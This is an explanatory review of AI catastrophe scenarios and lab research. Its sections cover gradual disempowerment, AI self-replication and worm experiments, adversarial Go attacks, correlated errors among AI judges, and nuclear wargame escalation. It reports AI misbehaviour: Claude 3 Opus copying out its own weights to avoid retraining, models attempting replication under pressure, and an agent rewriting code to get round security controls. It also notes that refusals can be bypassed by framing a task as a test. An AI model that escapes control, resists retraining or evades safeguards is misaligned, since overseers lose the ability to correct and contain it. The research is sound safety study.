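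Critch compares the production web to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Reforming or closing a single company would likewise change little. In his scenario, countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries without them. When people finally ask their governments to shut the production web down, doing so would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The factories eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

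Competition gives companies a reason to automate, but it is a weaker explanation for why they would kill their customers. An automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could compete just as hard, and it would have to preserve the oxygen they need. Critch's ending therefore also depends on directors being unable to tell what their software is aiming at. Software about as good as a human manager could start the process, but finishing it would require robots that mine, build and repair things without human help.

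Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think it matters more, though it is less obvious, that governments and companies need people to pay taxes, do the work and carry out orders, and that people can refuse. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, much as some oil states fund themselves from oil, and would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

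Fixing this problem in one part of society can create it in another. If the state shares out the profits of AI, for instance, people no longer need wages, but the state gains new power over them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Either could happen without any AI plotting against people, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asked.

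The argument depends on AI being able to compete with people in almost every role, from manual work to companionship, which is at or beyond the upper end of limited AI. Unreliability also weakens the argument, because as long as an office needs people to correct its software's mistakes, those people can go on strike.

The fourth version of the argument assumes less about how competent the AI must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies ways that AI could cause disaster, lists the competence needed for gradual loss of control as "variable". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, shows how that might be so by contrasting a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock brings it down.

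Her example is set in 2035. Fake videos have made people distrust the news, governments watch everyone, criminals break into household devices, and automated trading has made markets volatile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war. This scenario requires several tools that are good at deception, hacking or trading, but none has to be generally intelligent.

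Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 spread and how much it disrupted. Those connections explain how a collapse could reach every country but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and the same connected world recovered from the pandemic. Her account makes a disaster on the fourth step of the scale of harm easier to imagine, but gives much less reason to think it would be permanent.

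### Mediocre AI and too much trust

In *Slopworld 2035*, a story by the blogger titotal, AI takes over work without being good at it. A corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99% of its architects and offers a friendly chatbot that designs buildings. A developer named Thom uses it to order an art deco apartment block. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, there is no boiler room, and the windows let in so much heat that the tenants' cooling bills soar. A large part of an architect's job is telling clients when their ideas are bad, and the chatbot never did this for Thom.

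The system also does less than it appears to. The language model only fills in a form, which an ordinary algorithm turns into a building made of standard rooms. Low-paid workers in India quietly take over whenever a customer gets annoyed, and one overworked architect swaps in cheaper materials at the end.

Bad software stays in use because the people who could reject it don't have to live with it. Thom still makes more money than he would have with a normal firm. Vastum loses money, but its investors cover the losses because they expect the AI to improve. The tenants suffer from the mistakes, and a housing shortage leaves them nowhere else to go.

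The same thing then happens in one profession after another. When experts complain, companies assume they are just protecting their jobs. A series of crashes occurs in an airspace that has lost 90% of its air traffic controllers. With fewer experts to learn from, the AI gets worse, and the remaining experts spend their time fixing its errors. Finally, after an AI system does well in more than a million hours of simulated scenarios, an official connects it to the nuclear warning network. It mistakes a mass of escaped balloons for missiles, and the war that follows sends humanity back to the Stone Age.

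Until the balloons, people could reverse much of this at great expense. They could dismiss Vastum and train architects again, although nobody could bring back the passengers. The war makes the harm global and close to irreversible, and it depends on one reckless decision about nuclear weapons that a government could decline to make.

titotal does not present the story as a forecast and thinks it very unlikely. It would take better AI than existed when the post appeared, a much more trusting public, and an oligarchy strong enough to override the backlash. But titotal finds it more believable than the usual tales of superintelligence. The AI needs only to be good enough to fool people, and it can do the damage while sincerely trying to help. Better AI does not remove the danger either, if people's confidence in it grows faster than its ability.

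The evidence for this scenario comes from real, embarrassing incidents. Lawyers filed documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. An eating disorders charity replaced its staff with a chatbot that told people to lose weight. In most of these incidents careless people were caught, and the charity soon withdrew its chatbot, so they are at least as much evidence that such mistakes can be reversed as they are reason for alarm.

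A smaller example seems more telling. A translation company began sending titotal's girlfriend machine translations to "proofread", at a lower rate than it paid for translating. The translations were so bad that correcting them took nearly as long as translating from scratch. The company had no reason to stop, because the lower rate saved it money even though the AI saved hardly any work.

### Why adoption might be slow and easy to reverse

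Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, doubt that society will hand control to AI so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide the spread of a technology into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage is slowed by different obstacles. A model may pass an exam years before it is reliable enough to sell, and a hospital may buy software years before it reorganises its wards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full effects of AI to take decades.

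In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that the harm comes when somebody deploys an AI system, which leaves many chances to intervene after its invention. They mention that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay in replacing it has been enormously expensive. An institution that changes so slowly seems unlikely to dismiss nine-tenths of its controllers quickly.

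Rapid progress in what AI can do does not refute this view, because the view depends on obstacles outside the AI. One obstacle is liability. A lender whose software breaks the law may have to compensate the people it turned down, and its insurer may demand human checks. Another is that customers can leave, as when a firm unhappy with its AI accountant cancels the subscription. These obstacles should hold back bad AI more than excellent AI, since bad AI gives people more reasons to complain, and this counts against being especially worried about mediocre systems.

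*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. Slow adoption also does not guarantee easy withdrawal, because an organisation that needs twenty years to install a new system may need another twenty to remove it.

People can also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules about AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which would leave some able to help others recover.

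This is a good reason to doubt that people would slide smoothly into a disempowerment that is "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, but less reason to expect them to win. Jedlička concedes that the loom-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and says that workers and firms whose income depends on AI might form a bloc to defend the technology. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will use AI to predict protests and stop them early.

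### Whether anyone can stop alone

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a firm may be free to stop handing control to unreliable AI but unable to afford to. Suppose two lenders each earn £10 million a year while their staff check the software's decisions. A lender that drops the checks saves £3 million and takes £1 million of business from its rival, but its bad loans disrupt the market and cost each lender £2.5 million.

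| What the lenders do | Yearly profit if each bears the losses that reach it | Yearly profit if a lender must pay for all the losses it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the checks | £10m each | £10m each |
| One drops them | £11.5m for that lender, £6.5m for its rival | £9m each |
| Both drop them | £8m each | £8m each |

In the middle column, each lender does better by dropping the checks, whatever its rival does. Both then end up with £8 million, when they would have had £10 million if both had kept the checks. A lender that restores its checks while its rival does not ends up with £6.5 million. If lenders have to pay for the damage they cause, keeping the checks is always the better choice.

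The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether those who make a mistake suffer the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to courts, regulators and angry customers. Courts do not stop Critch's production web because its goods are so cheap that nobody can show how it has harmed consumers. Thom's tenants have nowhere else to live, and the benefits office's claimants cannot take their claims to a competitor.

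Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. These figures would measure how much people delegate to AI, but they would not settle the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change work profoundly.

Following organisations that try to pull back from automation would be more informative. Researchers could take a hundred lenders and benefits offices whose automated decisions had gone badly wrong and look at them again three years later. If most had restored human checks and kept their customers or budgets, that would support the view of Narayanan and Kapoor. If those that restored the checks had shrunk or quietly dropped them again, while the others grew, that would support the views of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues. The comparison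 would have to separate places where the law requires such checks from places where it does not, because a rule that binds every competitor can let organisations pull back without losing out to rivals, even in a fierce market.

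## Laboratory experiments on AI that copies itself

Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes that AI systems which got loose could find computers to run on and multiply there. Researchers have since tested parts of that assumption. What their results mean depends on a simple condition: a population of escaped copies grows only if new copies appear faster than people shut down the old ones. If N₀ copies add a fraction *a* of their number each month and lose a fraction *s*, then after *t* months there are

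N = N₀ × (1 + a − s)^t.

For example, if 1,000 copies add 30% a month and people remove 20%, there will be about 3,100 after a year. If the copies multiply at the same rate but people remove 40% a month, about 280 will be left. The number of copies grows only if the average copy makes more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. It makes 1.5 in the first case (30 ÷ 20) and 0.75 in the second (30 ÷ 40).

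The real rates of copying and removal would change as easy targets run out and defenders learn. The experiments provide a good deal of evidence about how well AI can copy itself in favourable conditions, but almost none about how fast people would remove the copies.

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defined "rogue replication" as a separate kind of threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). AI companies have given this threat less weight in their safety rules over time. Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a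 model's release. Models' measured ability to replicate rose steeply over the same period.

An escaped copy has to rent a computer or break into one. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, is sceptical of the whole idea, but he thinks ordinary online work, such as freelance writing or reporting software bugs for a reward, could pay for an agent's computing, though probably not for training new models. Crime brings in more money, and Rohlf puts the average ransom that hackers extracted in 2024 at about $5 million. Air and colleagues put the rent of one A100, a data-centre chip that can run a fairly capable model, at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year. One such ransom would keep between 285 and 570 copies running for a year. But crime also attracts police and security researchers, so it could speed up the removal of copies as well as the copying.

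### Testing the skills one at a time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI needs to copy itself. Its tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model on a new computer, and staying there. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

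In an early result, Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model needs only a 6.7% chance of success on each one to reach 50% (1 − 0.933^10). Such a low success rate may be enough if an agent can safely fail and start again, but not if its first failure alerts a bank.

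AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves and to keep their access.

RepliBench scores these skills separately, but a real escape would need all of them in sequence. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6^4), even if no one tried to stop it. AISI judged that models at that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also warned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being asked.

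### Breaking in and setting up a copy

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in 2026. They gave an agent one instruction, to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there. The target ran a small web application with a single planted weakness. The researchers told the agent where the target was but not what the weakness was. A run succeeded if the copy on the second computer answered questions.

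| Model | Released | Working copies, leaving out runs where the model refused | Working copies in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open weights | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open weights | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

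The headline rates leave out refusals, which makes a large difference for GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen model. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring ability, because a determined person can often get round a refusal by describing the task as a contest or a safety test. Each rate is based on few runs, so the 33% for GPT-5.4 is compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 50%.

The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves, because the Claude and GPT weights sit on their makers' computers. The 81% therefore measures how well a strong model can break into a vulnerable machine and set up somebody else's model. To spread in the same way, Claude would first have to steal its own weights and would then need more powerful hardware. The Qwen models copied themselves, which was possible because anyone can download their weights.

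Setting up the copy was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but it produced a working copy in only six. Most of the later model's improvement came in setting up the copy, which is the kind of ordinary technical work that companies train their models to do. It would be difficult to limit this part of the ability without making the models worse at other technical work.

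Copies could also make further copies. In one test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to the United States, then to Finland, then to India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This test doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. In a more controlled series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, although the targets differed at each step.

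Palisade also built a public simulator that applies the measured rates to an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the tests. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which the researchers call an upper limit, not a realistic baseline. Reaching 13,000 from one copy takes about 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. At that rate, another twelve hours would produce 169 million copies, each of which needs a powerful chip. Only millions of the type of chip used in the tests have shipped, so the simulated outbreak would run out of hardware within a day.

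### A worm on 33 machines

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Older worms carried a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, so people could stop them by repairing those weaknesses. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*).

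Guan and colleagues tested the worm on a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. It ran on an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single chip. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one agent and left it alone for seven days. On average, it identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and placed working copies of the agent on 20.4 of them. The copies made further copies for 5.1 generations on average, and for seven in the longest runs. The researchers also say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but they get that figure by dividing the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 weaknesses. The worm gained control of 70% of the 33 machines.

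Only 44% of the agent's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Most of the others failed because it chose a sensible plan but then wrote faulty code. When one copy failed, others tried again, which made up for the agent's limited skill. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. Yet after a week nearly a third of the machines were still outside its control, so some must have been much harder to take over than others. Repetition helps more when failures are accidental than when the agent lacks a skill.

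Once the agent controlled a machine, it launched a copy there 88% of the time. Palisade's agents did worse at this stage, but the two results are not directly comparable because Guan and colleagues had written special tools to handle the copying. They did so after finding that the model kept making mistakes when it did the job alone. A worm that a person has built carefully can therefore spread using a weaker model than an AI system would need to organise its own escape.

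Only five of the network's 33 machines counted as having a chip that could run the language model. A copy on any other machine was just a small program that sent requests to a model running elsewhere. In the main runs, the model ran for every copy on a shared pool of chips that the researchers provided, which may have made the spread faster than it would be in practice. In a separate test, the agent succeeded in installing the language model on a captured machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

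This arrangement lets the worm reach machines that can't run a model, but it also gives defenders a shortcut, because cutting off every chip that runs the model for the worm would leave the other copies unable to plan attacks. Defenders would have to find all of these chips, since the worm switches to another when one disappears. Guan and colleagues say that surviving copies could also retake cleaned machines, though nobody tried to clean any during the experiment.

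Even under these conditions, the worm spread at a steady rate at first rather than exponentially, then slowed as it ran out of machines that were easy to infect. It added about three copies a day on average over the week. Three a day is 30% growth when there are ten copies but only 15% when there are twenty, so the fraction *a* in the growth formula shrank as the number of copies grew.

Repairing known flaws may give less protection than it used to. Guan and colleagues set up three more machines with flaws that had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. They supplied public information about the flaws while the worm was running, and the worm took control of a machine in 41 of 67 attempts. Companies often need weeks to install a repair, so an agent that can act on an announcement within days could break in before they finish.

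The agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the machines it had captured. The researchers had foreseen that they could not trust any safeguard the agent could reach, so they enforced its limits from outside the virtual machines and checked its records against independent evidence. They kept control of the agent, but they had designed the network for that purpose, whereas an ordinary company would have to impose such limits after the worm had arrived.

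### How much harder real networks would be

Both groups deliberately made their targets easy to attack. Every machine in the Guan experiment had at least one planted weakness, no intrusion-detection software was running, and the worm did nothing to conceal its activity. Palisade's targets had no defensive layers, and they stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, comparing such test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly expected much less frightening results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

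Model size is the most concrete problem. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and O'Reilly thinks that sending so much data through a company's network at every step would give the intruder away. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, makes the same point about the most powerful models, which need far more resources. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI. This is partly convincing, because those organisations are also the ones with suitable chips. Guan's arrangement also weakens the objection, because most of its copies never receive the model.

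Air and colleagues say the main bottleneck is probably finding suitable targets, because only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have the right chips, and fewer still are both reachable and vulnerable. Their experiment skipped this step by giving the agent a target's address.

A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Qwen3.6-27B took about 50 minutes per successful copy and succeeded in about a third of its attempts, so if failures take as long as successes, it needs 2.5 hours to make one copy in the laboratory. If only one machine in 200 were suitable and the agent spent ten minutes examining each, it would take 33 hours to find a target. It would need three targets for each success, so a new copy would take about 4.3 days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. The table shows how many successors a copy would make if people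 removed it after three or ten days.

| Conditions | Time to make one copy | Successors if removed after 10 days | Successors if removed after 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: every target is weak and its address is known | 2.5 hours | 96 | 29 |
| One machine in 200 is suitable | 4.3 days | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The one-in-200 figure and the ten minutes are invented. Ten days is the time to detect an ordinary intruder, and an AI whose activity is conspicuous could take more or less time to detect. But no plausible human response would be fast enough in the first row, while the result in the second row depends on how fast people respond. The laboratory results therefore cannot show whether an outbreak would grow on the internet without measurements of how common suitable machines are and how long a copy survives on them.

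Rohlf gives reasons to expect that self-copying AI would not survive long. Internet-wide worms became rarer by the 2010s because software became harder to attack, companies installed patches sooner, and defenders organised to shut down outbreaks. He also argues that an agent can rarely study a remote system closely enough to find new flaws, and that defenders will use the same AI to strengthen their own software. Guan and colleagues partly agree with the last point, since they suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses.

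In October 2024 Rohlf called autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no existing model had the necessary hacking ability. That reason no longer holds, since within two years models that run on one chip were breaking into test machines and copying themselves. His points about defence and visibility still stand, because neither experiment tested them.

Many more devices would be suitable targets if smaller models could copy themselves. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. In their tests at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could perform many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when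 combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that small models would reach that level by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate.

They expect such a population to take days to double, far longer than in Palisade's simulator. It would still be difficult to remove, because it could not be switched off from one central place and few people check what software is running on appliances such as ovens. A copy that needs five days to make a successor can still spread if it survives for a month. However, the copies would be much less capable than the best models, and so far from the millions of tireless experts Karnofsky describes.

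### Copying the instructions without the model

An agent may be able to copy itself without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from 2026, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools. These agents differ from one another in a few text files that contain their instructions and memory. The files total about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of the Qwen weights in Palisade's experiment. The agent can copy them to a rented server, install OpenClaw there and continue to use a model over the internet, as its owner did. The essay attributes the idea to RepliBench, which included this possibility in 2025.

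In the essay's harmless example, Alice asks her agent to duplicate itself. While she sleeps, it rents a server through her account, copies its files there and starts the second agent. The result is a rogue deployment if nobody is supervising the copies, or if an agent does this without being asked.

Copying is so easy here that agents are limited instead by their need for a server, a model and eventually some money. Some servers are free, and people have experimented with agents that try to cover their own costs through small jobs, prediction markets or new cryptocurrencies, but many of these attempts fail. Each of these needs also gives someone a way to stop the agent. A hosting company can close the server, a model provider can refuse its requests, and a payment firm can freeze its funds.

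Many agents can be disabled at once if they depend on the same model provider. A provider that learned to recognise these agents might disable 95% of them in one day. A population growing by 10% a month would need 31 months to recover from that, whereas one that doubled every five days would recover in about three weeks. Such a sweep therefore has a lasting effect only if growth is slow or defenders keep looking for survivors. *Emotet*, which is conventional malware, was spreading again within a year of a coordinated police operation against it by eight countries.

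Agents might also escape a sweep by switching to another provider or to an open-weight model running on machines that nobody polices. Running their own model would become easier if small models continue to improve, but the agents would again need suitable hardware. *Personality Self-Replicators* rates the probable harm as similar to that of computer viruses, including scams, spam and wasted computing, and does not consider these agents a likely threat to humanity's existence. That would put them near the bottom of the scale of harm, unless they damaged something a whole country relied on.

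### Who would start the copying

In the Palisade and Guan experiments, people told the agents to spread. Criminals and governments could do the same with open-weight models. Whoever releases such an agent chooses its goal, but may be unable to recall the copies later. Watkins regards attackers who use AI to speed up familiar kinds of hacking as a more realistic near-term worry than a model roaming the internet by itself.

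The evidence that models would copy themselves on their own initiative is weaker, and results depend heavily on the circumstances. In an experiment described by Air and colleagues, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, it copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a suitable group of computers. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the models became more capable of replicating.

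A population of agents could become more inclined to spread even if few of them were at first. An agent's text files change as it adds notes to its memory, and its copies inherit the changes. If one agent in a thousand happens to acquire instructions that make it copy itself every week, and the others never copy themselves, its descendants will outnumber the rest within ten weeks (2^10 = 1,024), provided that nobody removes them. This could happen without a more capable model or a plan shared by all the agents, as long as copies survive long enough to make more copies. Early removal therefore matters more than it would for a program that never changes.

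## Laboratory experiments on hidden weaknesses, shared errors and escalation

A robustness failure can happen in a system that never copies itself or leaves the place where its owners put it. Researchers have studied such failures with board games, exam questions and simulated wars. These experiments can be safely repeated thousands of times, but none closely resembles a real accident.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

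Go is a board game in which two players use stones to surround territory. For years, computers have been much better at it than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for hidden weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it learned only how to beat that one opponent. It first found a way to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When the researchers blocked that trick, the attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround and capture it, a threat KataGo failed to detect in time.

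The ring attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, about 2,400 times as many as KataGo needs to be much stronger than any person. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the attack and used it, without a computer's help, to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to the program's training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this had worked and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, but it also lost to ring attacks. The table gives results for the developer's defence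 and the nine-round training.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
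| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The defended programs learned to beat the attacks they had practised against, but lost to rings of a slightly different size or shape, which a person could defend against as easily as the earlier ones. KataGo's developer had devoted less than 1% of its practice games to the problem, so that defence may have failed only because little effort went into it. But in the nine-round defence, 18% of the games were against an attacker, and training a new attacker to beat the defended program still took less than 5% of the computing used to train that program.

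These figures describe programs from 2022 to 2024, and later ones may be harder to defeat. They also depend on an assumption that favours the attacker, which is that it can practise against a copy of its target as often as it likes. A bank would probably notice thousands of failed attempts on its own systems, but an attacker can practise unnoticed on any model whose weights are public. The ring trick also worked on Go programs that the attacker had never played.

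Losing at Go harms nobody, so the experiments show nothing directly about the scale of harm. They are more informative about reversal. Anyone can stop a Go program in a moment, but after nearly a year and a half of attempted repairs the flaw was still there. The owner of a medical or financial system with such a flaw might have to choose between switching it off and running it in the knowledge that someone could exploit it. (The same kind of flaw could help people if an AI ever held power over them.)

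### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Having several AI systems check each other is a weaker defence against hidden flaws when they are copies of one model, because copies tend to repeat the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each miss 5% of the faults in bridge designs, all ten will miss about one fault in ten trillion (0.05^10), whereas ten identical copies of one reviewer will all miss the same one in twenty.

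Even a small shared blind spot limits how much extra reviewers can help. If ten reviewers are all unable to recognise the same 1% of faults, and miss other faults independently, about 1% of faults will get past all ten. Adding another hundred reviewers with the same blind spot won't bring that below 1%.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared more than 350 models. On a set of questions with four options each, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

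Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but choosing different suppliers did not solve the problem, because more accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies and designs. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already found that models' wrong answers were correlated and used the pattern to sort models into families.

Shared errors matter for oversight because companies use some models to check others. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the one it is checking will mark that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, and that some judges especially overrated models from the same company.

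*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* is the title of a study of AI judging panels that *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites. A standard formula shows how nine judges could be worth so little. If the average correlation between judges' errors is *r*, then *n* judges are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two, and a thousand judges are worth only 2.3.

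Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see what shared judgements might do outside a test. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75^20). If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have received none. When each firm picked a model at random, around 20% received none. Using a variety of models therefore left far fewer people without an interview than using a single model, but far more than independent choices would have. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable, and twenty careful human recruiters might have turned them down too.

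There are also reasons to be cautious about the exam results. A well-written wrong answer tempts people too, so people who make mistakes would probably choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which would make the best models look more alike than they are. The models tested are also old now, though in late 2026 Kelly and colleagues found much newer models from three companies failing the same question.

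More importantly, the agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often both are wrong. If each model gets one question in a thousand wrong, both can be wrong on at most one in a thousand, however similar they are.

A wrong answer in an exam also does no harm by itself. For a shared error to harm a whole society, many organisations would have to rely on the models for similar work, encounter the same problem at about the same time, and act before anyone noticed. An exam tests none of these conditions, which automated traders came close to meeting in the 2010 flash crash.

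### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A single bad decision could start a nuclear war and do irreversible harm to whole countries. Several groups have therefore had language models play national leaders in a crisis.

In an early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country. Each day for two weeks, the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios, one of which began without conflict.

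GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The eight countries took hundreds of actions between them, so GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation in the scenario that began peacefully. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose a nuclear attack in about 7% of its actions, once with the stated reason "We have it! Let's use it."

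All of these models are now obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three later ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though newer versions have since replaced these too. The models played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

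By Payne's count, at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and at least one threatened an all-out nuclear strike in 16 (76%). The exception to nuclear use was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The count of 20 may be slightly too high, because it seems to include every move at or above the level of battlefield use, and some of the higher moves are only threats. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two.

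| Model | Battlefield nuclear use or beyond | Threat of an all-out strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14, both through simulated accidents |

Eight of the options were concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them, even when losing. Threats did not work well, as opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

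GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75% of its games when there was one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have thought it cautious, which shows how testing can miss a robustness failure.

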